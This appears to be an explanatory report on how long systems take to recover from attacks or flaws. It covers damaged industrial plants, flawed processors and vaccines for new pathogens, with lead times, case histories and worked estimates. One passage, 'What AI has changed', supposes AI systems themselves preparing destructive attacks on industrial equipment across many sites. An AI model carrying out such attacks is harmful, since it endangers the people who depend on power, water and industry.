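One defense is to separate the plant's network from the office network and the internet, so that traffic between them passes only through a few guarded points. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes defenses that make a route harder to use, such as a second login step, from those that remove the route. Closing a single remote connection can take minutes, but redesigning a whole plant's network can take months or years, because engineers first have to find out which machines need to communicate and may have to wait for a shutdown to move them. Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81 percent of its assessments.

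In the earlier examples, the chance of a successful attack was 1 in 500 per day. At that rate, a 15-month wait for a patch carries a risk of about 60 percent. If separation made success ten times less likely on any given day, the risk over the same 15 months would be about 9 percent. To get the same result from faster patching, the plant would have to install the patch within about six weeks.

But delaying an intruder helps only if someone detects the intrusion. Dragos found that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks before anyone detected them. By Schwartau's rule, a barrier would then have to hold for more than 42 days even if the defenders reacted at once.

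Physical interlocks protect a machine regardless of what its controller commands. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical trip cuts off the steam to a turbine that spins too fast. These interlocks contain no software for an intruder to change. They act within seconds, but adding one to an existing plant takes an engineering study and usually a shutdown. Many plants have instead moved safety functions into separate controllers, which intruders can attack. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and no equipment was destroyed.

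The quickest fallback is to run the equipment by hand. In 2023, attackers disabled a pumping station's controls at a Pennsylvania water authority through a controller that still had its factory password. Workers switched to manual operation, and the water kept flowing. Switching takes minutes or hours if staff know how to do it and can reach the site. It works less well if hundreds of sites fail together, or if a process changes too quickly for people to control.

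*Cybersecurity's Bottleneck* defends this kind of layering with a test in which a leading AI model scanned hardened versions of the Linux operating system thousands of times without breaking in. The result is encouraging, but newer models have since appeared, and few plants are as well hardened.

### Waiting for new machinery

When the protections fail and a machine breaks, how long restoration takes depends on what has to be replaced. The table gives recent waits for three kinds of equipment. The turbine figures come from Noble, who manages gas turbine research at EPRI. The switchgear figures come from Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, which reports on a study by Rystad Energy. Switchgear consists of the breakers and switches that connect parts of the grid and cut the current when something goes wrong. *Qatar LNG plant damage could take five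 years to fix* (Aris, 2026) describes air separation units, which cool air to about −190°C to split it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon for industrial use.

| Equipment | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | More than 5 years |
| Smaller gas turbine | 18 to 36 months |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 2 to 3 years in Europe and North America |
| Standard medium-voltage switchgear | 24 to 32 weeks |
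| Air separation unit | 3 to 4 years, including installation |

Gas turbine makers have far more orders than they can fill. Customers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines in 2025, up from 399 in 2024. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) puts GE Vernova's backlog alone at 116 gigawatts, more than the whole world ordered in 2025. Noble says castings, factory space, assembly capacity and skilled workers limit production. Turbine blades sit in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so they need internal cooling channels and protective coatings that few suppliers can make. Noble warns that adding suppliers too quickly could produce parts that wear out early.

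High-voltage breakers have much the same supply problems as transformers. In *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain*, Jereza (2026) attributes waits of two years or more to imports, limited domestic production and too much customization. Jereza heads the Department of Energy's electricity office, which plans to spend up to $375 million on the supply chain and hopes to cut lead times by up to 10 percent, or about ten weeks of a two-year wait.

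Waits for breakers may have peaked, though the evidence is thin. Wood Mackenzie reported an average of 151 weeks for high-voltage breakers at the end of 2023, more than double the figure a year earlier and close to the top of the current range. McDonnell still reports in *Surge in grid spending tests utility supply chains* that waits for grid equipment have grown from under a year to as long as three or four years. Boucher and colleagues give an average of only 44 weeks for switchgear in mid-2025, but they don't specify the voltage, and their average may include a lot of standard equipment.

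An air separation unit takes so long partly because of its heat exchangers, which are aluminum blocks joined in vacuum furnaces to very fine tolerances. Only five companies make them, and Aris puts the wait for the exchangers alone at 12 to 18 months or longer. Some of the article's technical detail comes from an engineer's social media post, so the figures are less reliable than those for turbines.

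War damage in Qatar gives some idea of how these waits affect repair times. In March 2026, Iranian missiles hit two units that liquefy natural gas and one that turns gas into liquid fuels. *$25 Billion in Middle East War Damage To Disrupt Energy Supply Chains* (Journal of Petroleum Technology, 2026) reported Rystad's warning that the liquefaction units could need up to five years, because only three companies make the large turbines that drive their compressors. The estimate had improved by December, when *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27* (Varghese, 2026) reported that Qatar's energy minister expected the two units back between mid and late 2029. Crews had already finished the mechanical repairs on the liquid-fuels unit, less than nine months after the strike.

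The damage to each unit evidently mattered as much as the published lead times, and luck mattered too. Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that a Saudi refinery restarted quickly after a drone attack because maintenance teams were already on site for a planned overhaul.

### What digital attacks have broken

In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only commands. The test showed that such an attack was possible, but not how difficult it would be for an outsider, because the researchers had chosen the machine and knew exactly how it was connected.

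The best-known attacks on working grids did much less physical damage. In December 2015, hackers cut power to more than 230,000 people in parts of western Ukraine, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). Power returned within about six hours, largely because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The attackers had also ruined some communication equipment, and the utilities had to work with reduced automation for months. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Later analysis suggested that the attackers had tried and failed to damage equipment as operators restored the power.

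In December 2025, attackers damaged controllers at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The grid operator lost its connection to the farms, but they kept generating electricity. At a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data.

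The first account missed that the attackers had also shut down a steam turbine at a smaller plant serving 50,000 residents. CERT Polska disclosed this in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026). The plant's operators responded quickly enough that the outage was short and nobody lost heating.

The Record quotes Dragos as saying that the attackers "disabled key equipment beyond repair". This was control and communication equipment, not generators. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* reports that engineers found a way to repair some of the controllers but could not restore other devices on site. Replacement controllers are normally catalogue items, unlike large turbines, though old models may be hard to find. The power stayed on because most industrial devices stay in their last known state when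 they lose contact with the control room.

Confirmed cases of digital attacks destroying heavy machinery are even rarer. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, probably wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran, and Iran apparently replaced them within months. In 2014, Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported massive damage at an unnamed steelworks. In 2022, hackers released a video that they said showed a fire they had caused at an Iranian steel plant, but the company denied serious harm. No publicly confirmed digital attack has destroyed a large power transformer or large gas turbine.

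That is a handful of cases in almost two decades, whereas Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organizations hit by ransomware in 2025 alone. Ransomware typically leaves the machines intact but stops operators from seeing or controlling them, so recovery means rebuilding computers. The count of physical damage may be too low, given the eight-month silence about the second Polish plant. Still, a company would struggle to hide the loss of a machine that takes five years to replace.

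### What AI has changed

Finding flaws in old controllers long required a skilled researcher and a lot of time, a protection that *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck* calls "accidental armor." AI has removed much of that protection, and a plant that cannot install patches is left with more known flaws.

A destructive attack takes more than finding a flaw, however. Dragos told SecurityWeek that the group it blames for the Polish attack could have done more damage but seemed to have been in a hurry. It said that doing more would have taken a lot of time, partly because the group would have had to write software for each site. Most of that preparation is study and programming, which AI can speed up and carry out for many sites at once. The rarity of physical damage so far is therefore weak evidence that it will stay rare when attackers have capable AI or are themselves AIs. Relief valves and mechanical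 trips are a better reason for confidence, because they work the same way however well the attacker has prepared.

Demand for AI has made some of the slowest repairs take even longer. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive cites AI infrastructure as one reason turbine deliveries now take five years. A power company that lost a large turbine today might not get a replacement until 2031 or later.

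## How long it takes to correct or replace a chip

A patch changes the instructions a chip carries out, but nobody can alter a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory. If the fault is in the circuits, engineers can correct the design for new chips, but owners have to replace the chips they already use. Correcting a design usually takes months, and replacing the chips in use takes years. The speed of replacement depends on fabs, the factories that make chips. A fab may need only days to restart after an earthquake, but building a new one can take more than four years.

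### Correcting the design

Engineers first change the design and check that the change works without breaking anything else. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that such checking takes up to 70 percent of the effort in a chip project. Specialists then make new photomasks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer with light. According to SemiAnalysis, the most advanced chips have more than 60 printed layers, each with its own mask, and a full set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars. The fabrication plant builds the layers one at a time. Another plant then cuts the wafer into chips and packages them, and engineers test them.

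Wafer processing takes weeks or months, and wafers spend most of that time waiting in front of machines, according to EmbeddedRelated. By a common rule of thumb, each layer takes a day to a day and a half, so 60 layers take two to three months. Simple chips are much faster to make. *Jumping Through Hoops*, a blog post by the small chipmaker Tekmos, gives eight weeks for a gate array, a chip that fabs make in advance except for its final wiring. Masks take one week, wafers three, packaging two, testing one and shipping one. A customer who pays for priority can get the chips in under three weeks, but a fab can rush only a few batches this way because rushed batches go ahead of all the others.

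Engineers can use a similar shortcut on a complex chip if new wiring in the upper layers can correct the fault. The fab can then finish wafers it had set aside half-made. A deeper fault means starting again with blank wafers. In both cases, making the chip again from corrected masks is called a "respin", which WikiChip describes as a last resort because of the cost. An executive at the design firm Arteris says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Designs Getting Squeezed* that some chip companies plan for no respins and fix any faults in software.

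The design stage is getting faster. Chen (2026) says in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that engineers can now often contain in days a problem that used to take weeks or even a quarter. If redesign falls from eight weeks to one, but masks, wafers, packaging and tests still take 20 weeks, the full cycle shrinks only from 28 weeks to 21.

### Spectre and Meltdown

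In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in nearly every processor of the previous few decades. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. They discard the results if the prediction was wrong, but traces remain in the chip's fast memory, and a hostile program can use these to infer passwords and other data it shouldn't be able to read.

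Researchers had told Intel about the flaws in June 2017, so software companies had time to prepare and released the first patches within days of the disclosure. Intel also issued new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out more complex ones. A computer can load new microcode when it starts. Later in January 2018, Intel told customers to stop installing the first version because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. Intel's chief executive told Fortune (2018) that by mid-March the company had finished updates for chips up to five years old.

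*From Silicon to Boot Code* (Mastora and Sullivan, 2026) examined a widely used collection of firmware, the code that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Engineers wrote Spectre fixes at 10 places in it and copied them by hand into older versions 22 times. One fix in the wider sample took 62 days to reach every affected version.

The updates also made computers slower. AnandTech's *Intel at Hot Chips 2018* puts the loss at 3 to 10 percent on the newest machines and more on older ones. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations* reports losses of up to 10 percent for some business uses, and larger losses when programs read and write a lot of stored data. A data center already running at full load would need 11 percent more servers to make up for a 10 percent loss, so a software fix can create demand for hardware.

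In March 2018, Intel announced plans for chips with hardware fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, as AnandTech's *Intel Publishes Spectre & Meltdown Hardware Plans* describes. The first corrected laptop chips came out that August, about 15 months after Intel learned of the flaws. The corrected server chips, Cascade Lake, went on general sale in April 2019, after 22 months. Of the six related flaws listed in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Whiskey Lake Brings In-Silicon Meltdown and Foreshadow Fixes*, Cascade Lake fixed only two entirely in hardware, and the other four still needed help from firmware, microcode or the operating system. Intel also kept launching chips without the hardware fixes, including one announced in October 2018 that relied on software and firmware (Shilov, 2018, *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*).

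### Flaws in newer chips

Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi showed in *Branch Privilege Injection* that Intel's built-in hardware protection against one form of Spectre could fail because the processor sometimes updated its predictions too late. They reported this to Intel in September 2024, according to CyberInsider, and Intel's own *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) announced a microcode update eight months later, in May 2025. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reports that the update slowed a test machine by up to 2.7 percent, while software-only fixes reduced performance by 1.6 to 8.3 percent. Intel found no slowdown beyond normal variation in its own tests.

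AMD had said that two flaws disclosed in July 2025 did not affect Zen 5, its newest processor design. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD corrected this in 2026, acknowledging by November that both flaws and a third did affect Zen 5. The flaws might let a program already running on the machine infer another program's data, though neither AMD nor Google reported any attacks.

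New microcode for Zen 5 had been available since September 23. But full protection also requires an operating system update, and 50 days later Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the third flaw only in "unstable", its development version. Google's customers also had to fully stop and then start their virtual machines, because an ordinary restart was not enough. Most of the delay in fixing this hardware flaw came from the same steps that slow ordinary patches.

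Flaws like these are only part of what chipmakers have to fix. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws that month, some with no fix yet. The count includes flaws in the companies' software, so it is a poor measure of how often the circuits are at fault.

### Replacing the chips in use

A corrected design protects only the people who buy the new chip. Large cloud companies usually assume in their accounts that a server lasts five or six years, and some machines last longer. Google's July 2025 instructions covered AMD's Rome processors, which went on sale in 2019, according to The Hacker News. AMD has published a workaround for a newly found flaw in its first Zen chips, which date from 2017.

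If owners replace 20 percent of their chips each year, the time it takes to remove a flawed design depends heavily on which chips they replace. The table compares owners who always retire the oldest machines with owners who replace a random fifth of the remaining flawed chips each year.

| Share of flawed chips replaced | Oldest first | Random fifth of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |
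| 90 percent | 4.5 years | 10.3 years |
| 99 percent | 5 years | 20.6 years |

A cloud company with a fixed schedule is closer to the middle column. The world's mix of office computers, cash registers and industrial controllers is probably closer to the right-hand column, because some owners keep a machine until it breaks. Both columns count from when corrected chips go on sale. Intel needed 15 to 22 months for its first corrected silicon, so even on a fixed schedule, replacing half of the chips takes about four years from the first report.

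Even in an emergency, production capacity would limit how quickly flawed chips could be replaced. In a hypothetical case with 10 million servers in use, factories might make 3 million server chips a year, 2 million to replace old ones and 1 million for growth. Replacing all the flawed chips would take 3.3 years even if every new chip were used for that purpose, and no one could add servers in the meantime, including the companies that build data centers for AI.

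### Building a fab

Manufacturers would need more fabs to go faster than that. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) compared about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to production.

| Location | Average days from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
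| China | 701 |
| United States | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* reports that VerWey attributes the American figure to complicated regulation. The gap has widened, and in the 2010s construction averaged 918 days in the United States and 642 in Taiwan. These figures leave out the time before construction starts. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a finding that permits for larger American projects can take 12 to 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that the engineering company Exyte estimates 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States with permits included, partly because American crews do not build around the clock. Much of the difference therefore comes from rules and working hours that a government could change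 in an emergency, but even Taiwan's 19 months is a long time.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took about four and a half years to get its first Arizona fab from announcement to volume production. It announced the fab in May 2020, started building in 2021 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024. Its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about three years. TrendForce reports that Intel and Samsung also fell behind schedule in the United States. Intel delayed its Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026, and later to 2030 or 2031.

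A new fab also needs lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) ones, which print the finest patterns. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML needs 22 weeks to build and test one and wants to cut this to 15 or 16. ASML has almost sold out its 2027 production, so a new customer may wait much longer. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and planned more than 60 for 2026, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that the newest model weighs 150 tons, arrives in 250 crates, and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble on site.

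### Restoring a damaged fab

Repairing a fab is usually much faster than building one. On March 19, 2021, a fire damaged part of a plant in Naka, Japan, that belonged to Renesas, a major supplier of chips for cars. Suppliers and builders sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help, and production restarted after 29 days (Renesas, 2021). Renesas reported that the last replacement machine arrived on May 27 and that the plant was at 88 percent of its old capacity by the end of May. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021), the plant reached full production on June 24, 97 days after the fire, which is about a seventh of the average time to build a fab.

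Earthquakes have caused even shorter stoppages. Within 10 hours of a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had recovered 70 percent of its machines in Taiwan, and its EUV machines were unharmed, according to Fortune (2024). TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that TSMC took a few days to return to normal after the January 2025 earthquake. After a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in December 2025, it was close to full production within two days, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025).

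A magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto on July 28, 2026. TSMC confirmed the same day that its building there was safe, but checking the machines took several days, according to Kim (2026) on the South Korean news site iNews24. The fab was back to normal within a week (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*, 2026). Sony began gradually restarting its nearby plant on August 4 and expected it to reach its earlier output by mid-August (Evertiq, *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility*, 2026).

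Wafers in the machines can be lost even when a fab restarts quickly. The January 2025 earthquake did no structural damage, but TSMC had to scrap some unfinished wafers (TSMC, 2025). According to its annual report, the company lost about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million) after insurance, compared with NT$3 billion from the April 2024 earthquake. Because an advanced wafer takes two to three months to produce, customers can run short of chips well after the fab is back at full speed.

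These recoveries were fast partly because the companies had prepared. Taiwan has about 2,200 earthquakes a year, so its chipmakers experience frequent, survivable failures, the kind Morone and Woodhouse found people learn from best. None of these events destroyed a fab. Replacing a destroyed fab would take closer to the time needed to build a new one, plus any wait for lithography machines.

### Deciding on protection years ahead

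Designers settle a processor's main features several years before it ships because all the later work builds on them. For example, Intel saved space in its recent designs by leaving out the circuits for Hyper-Threading, which lets one processor core work on two tasks at once. A patch cannot add the missing circuits. TechPowerUp's *Intel Confirms Hyper-Threading Flaw Across Multiple CPU Generations, No Fix Planned* says that the server chips due in 2027 will also lack Hyper-Threading and that it will return in 2028.

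Security features take at least as long. In 2018, Arm, whose designs most phones use, announced a way for hardware to catch common memory errors, but the first phone to offer it, Google's Pixel 8, went on sale in 2023. In *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (Turner, 2026), the founder of Dover Microsystems argues that processors still cannot detect when they are under attack. The founder has a financial interest in this claim, since the company sells a circuit that checks every instruction against security rules. The technology came out of a U.S. military research program that began in 2010, which shows how long such ideas can take to spread.

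If chipmakers agreed on a new protection in 2026 and shipped it in 2029, the schedule of replacing the oldest servers first would bring it to half of all servers by mid-2031 and to 90 percent by mid-2033. Buterin's proposal for AI chips that stop working unless international bodies renew their permission would face the same delay, since it would be most dependable on chips designed for it.

Designers can prepare for unforeseen flaws by building in switches that change how a circuit behaves. The operating system can apply AMD's workaround for its 2017 chips by setting a single bit in a control register. But designers have to guess which parts will need a switch.

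### What software can cover

Software can work around a hardware flaw when it can avoid or turn off the faulty behavior and the owner can accept the lost speed. Most flaws in the Spectre family meet both conditions. A Hyper-Threading fault that Intel described in November 2026, which can delay instructions on its 13th- and 14th-generation chips, probably does too. Intel does not plan to fix it in silicon, but TechPowerUp reports that a firmware update may help and that turning Hyper-Threading off should avoid the problem.

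Software updates cannot fix some chip flaws or repair physical damage. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the startup code of iPhones sold from 2011 onward. Apple had stored that code in read-only memory, so it could fix the flaw only in later models. An attacker needed physical access to the phone, which limited the danger. Some generations of Intel chips had a fault that made them request too much voltage, which gradually made some of them unstable. New microcode stopped the excess voltage but could not repair chips that had already worn out.

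Some flaws fall between these cases because software can block them only by making the chip much slower. A fix that halved the speed of every server would close the security hole within weeks, but owners would need twice as many servers to do the same work. In the earlier example, they would need another 10 million chips, which would take more than three years to produce.

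## How quickly vaccines can answer a new pathogen

Design takes up even less of the cycle for a vaccine than for a corrected chip. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). But Britain authorized the first vaccine to pass a large trial only 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and it took about 720 days for half of the world's people to complete a first course. (CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international organization that pays for vaccine development. It funds several of the vaccines in this section, so it has an interest in how their progress looks.)

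### From genome to trial doses

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. A genome is enough to start on a vaccine because some modern vaccines contain genetic instructions instead of pieces of the virus. A vaccinated person's cells use them to make a protein from the virus's surface, which the immune system learns to attack. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech deliver the instructions as messenger RNA (mRNA) in tiny particles of fat, while the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca use a harmless chimpanzee virus. Each method is a vaccine platform, a tested way of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new pathogen by changing one component.

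The 36-hour figure is a little misleading because researchers had done much of the thinking years earlier. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) explains that they already knew which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape because they had studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. A virus from an unfamiliar family would need more research first.

Developers then have to make doses that are pure and consistent enough to inject into people. Moderna had its first batch on day 42 and vaccinated its first volunteer about three weeks later. BioNTech adapted equipment it had set up for cancer treatments and made its first experimental batches in a week, a job that usually takes several months.

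### Trials and authorization

Vaccine trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen volunteers, Phase 2 compares doses and immune responses in a few hundred, and Phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease in thousands or tens of thousands. The table uses CEPI's dates to show how many days four COVID-19 vaccines spent in each part of the cycle, until a regulator with strict standards first authorized them.

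| Vaccine | Genome to first human dose | First human dose to start of Phase 3 | Start of Phase 3 to authorization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 103 | 95 | 128 | 326 |
| Moderna | 65 | 133 | 144 | 342 |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 103 | 35 | 216 | 354 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 193 | 47 | 173 | 413 |

Human trials and the review of their results took more than half of the total time in every case, and about four-fifths for Moderna.

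Phase 3 is slow largely because researchers have to wait for people to get infected. They give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then compare how many in each group fall ill. Suppose 20,000 people receive the placebo, 1 percent of unvaccinated people catch the disease each month, and the researchers need 150 cases to judge the vaccine. The placebo group alone produces 200 cases a month, so the researchers have enough cases in about three weeks. If only 0.1 percent catch it each month, the wait is seven and a half months. Trials finish sooner when the disease is spreading quickly. AstraZeneca ran late-stage trials in Brazil and South Africa partly because there were too few cases in the Northern Hemisphere at the time.

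Even so, these trials were quick by past standards. Phase 3 took about four months for the first vaccines, compared with the usual 26 to 48, and regulators finished their reviews in under a month instead of a year. Companies overlapped the phases, and regulators read the data as they came in. Developers also cut the idle time between steps, such as waiting for a committee to meet, from about 12 months to less than three weeks. This idle time resembles the institutional lag in patching, and the pandemic showed that organizations can remove most of it when they have the money and a strong enough reason.

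China and Russia authorized vaccines even sooner by not waiting for Phase 3 results. China authorized Sinopharm's vaccine on day 193 and Russia authorized Sputnik V on day 213, both based on safety data and immune responses. CEPI says these early approvals caused no evident harm. But the World Health Organization did not approve Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use until day 482, so early authorization mostly helped countries willing to accept weaker evidence.

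### Production and delivery

Vaccination outside trials began on December 8, 2020, six days after the British authorization. It could start so soon because manufacturers had begun making doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. AstraZeneca, for example, began commercial-scale production in early summer. If a trial had failed, the company would have had to throw the doses away.

Supplying the whole world took much longer. International targets called for vaccinating 20 percent, and later 40 percent, of people by the end of 2021. Vaccine shortages kept countries from meeting them, as Watson, Barnsley and colleagues report in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022). By the end of that year, about half of the world's people had completed a first course, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had received a dose. COVAX, the international program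 for sharing vaccines, started with too little money to secure early doses, and export bans and production problems also slowed it.

COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days to develop and, after authorization, about 394 more to reach half of the world's population. Even so, Watson and colleagues estimate from official death counts that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year.

### What the 100 Days Mission assumes

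The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 countries endorsed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. For vaccines, the target is emergency authorization and readiness for production at scale, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). A vaccine could therefore meet the target before anyone outside a trial had received a dose.

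CEPI estimated in 2022 that combining the best practices from COVID-19 would produce a vaccine in 250 to 300 days. Its 100-day plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing vaccine, eight weeks to test it and one week to authorize it. That is possible only if a great deal is ready beforehand:

- Prototype vaccines for the main virus families, so that developers are modifying something they already understand.
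- Trial sites around the world with trained staff and agreed procedures.
- Immune markers, meaning blood tests that show early whether a vaccine is likely to protect people.
- Factories that stay in use between emergencies and can switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks.
- Surveillance that finds and describes an outbreak early.

The immune markers save the most time, because they replace the wait for infections. Regulators already approve each year's flu vaccine without a new Phase 3 trial, since they know a lot about flu vaccines and the changes are small. With a new virus, the marker could be wrong. Researchers also have to work out first what level of immune response protects people, which is difficult for a virus that has rarely infected anyone. CEPI would accept the risk only for a severe, fast-spreading disease, starting with the people in most danger, and would keep collecting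 evidence on whether the vaccine works. An emergency authorization on day 100 would therefore rest on weaker evidence than Pfizer's did on day 326.

In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccines for the dangerous pathogens it tracks had moved to a later trial phase since its previous assessment. Research funding for those pathogens, excluding COVID-19 and two newly added viruses, fell by 29 percent in the 2024 financial year. The U.S. government, the largest funder, ended 22 mRNA projects in August 2025. The assessment also warned that nobody had properly tested the systems meant to start a rapid response.

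### The Bundibugyo outbreak

Four months later, on May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency two days later. Scientists had identified the virus in 2007, and it had caused only two known outbreaks before this one. Vaccine researchers had concentrated on a more common relative, Ebola virus (formerly called Zaire), according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*

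CEPI counts the 100 days from the emergency declaration, so day 100 was August 25. By then two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo were in Phase 1, one from Oxford and the Serum Institute of India and the other from Moderna. Preparations for a larger trial were under way, but no vaccine was close to authorization.

Some of the early work was very fast. The Serum Institute made trial doses in two weeks once it had the materials. Oxford vaccinated its first volunteer on July 24. AFP's *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab* (2026) quotes an Oxford researcher as saying that the team had gone from concept to clinic in eight weeks. ABC News' *Moderna begins Phase 1 clinical trial of Ebola vaccine* (2026) reports that Moderna announced on August 4 that its trial had begun. CEPI says the two trials took 12 and 13 weeks to reach their first doses, apparently counting from the first case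 reported to WHO. Counting from the emergency declaration, they took about 10 and 11 weeks.

WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on January 30, 2020. Oxford's first volunteer received a COVID-19 vaccine 84 days later, compared with 68 days after the emergency declaration for Bundibugyo. Moderna was slower for Bundibugyo, taking up to 79 days compared with 46 for COVID-19. Moderna had run animal studies on MERS before COVID-19 appeared, whereas nobody had substantial data on Bundibugyo vaccines made with the fastest platforms. That may explain part of the difference, though two vaccines are too few to be sure.

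Missing data also caused trouble later. Researchers had no quick way to measure immune responses to Bundibugyo, although the 100-day plan depends on such measurements. Laboratories had tests, chemicals and blood samples from survivors of related diseases, but they lost time arranging transport and cross-border agreements for the samples. Access to animal studies was also limited at first. CEPI had activated six networks of laboratories, factories and other partners within three days of the declaration, but some of them still had to find capacity or negotiate terms. Governments and laboratories could settle most of these terms before an outbreak, at little cost.

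### After day 100

The Tumaini trial, which is meant to test whether the vaccines work, still needed ethical and regulatory approval on October 13, day 149, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). It began later that month with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against Ebola virus that might also give some protection against Bundibugyo. On November 4, WHO's experts recommended adding the two new vaccines, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). The first participants received Oxford's vaccine on November 30, day 197, and Moderna's was due to follow shortly.

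The Tumaini trial offers vaccination to the contacts of people with confirmed infections, an approach known as ring vaccination. Because these contacts are at the highest risk, researchers need fewer participants than they would in a random sample of the population. Researchers can also add new vaccines as they become ready, without restarting the trial.

The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine by the time its efficacy trial began, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The DRC had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by November 29, Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports. That is about 50 doses per confirmed case, enough to vaccinate a large ring of people around each one, so production was not the main obstacle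 in this outbreak. Oxford took 68 days from the declaration to reach its first volunteer, and another 129 days to begin testing whether the vaccine prevents disease.

### How far a disease can spread in 100 days

If infections double every *d* days, they grow in *t* days by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days and grow about a million-fold. The table starts with 100 infections on the day of the declaration and assumes that nothing slows the spread. It includes day 326 because regulators first authorized a COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published.

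| Doubling time | Doublings in 100 days | Infections by day 100 | Infections by day 326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | 105 million | Everyone, by about day 131 |
| 10 days | 10 | 102,000 | Everyone, by about day 263 |
| 20 days | 5 | 3,200 | 8 million |
| 60 days | 1.7 | 320 | 4,300 |

Real epidemics slow down, as COVID-19 did. China had reported 41 cases when the genome was released, and the world had recorded about 2.3 million 100 days later, a doubling about every six days. Recorded cases then took an average of about 47 days to double, reaching more than 65 million by day 326 after the release. These figures are rough, because testing was scarce in early 2020 and missed most infections. Lockdowns and distancing gained a great deal of time, but they were so disruptive that few countries would want to repeat them.

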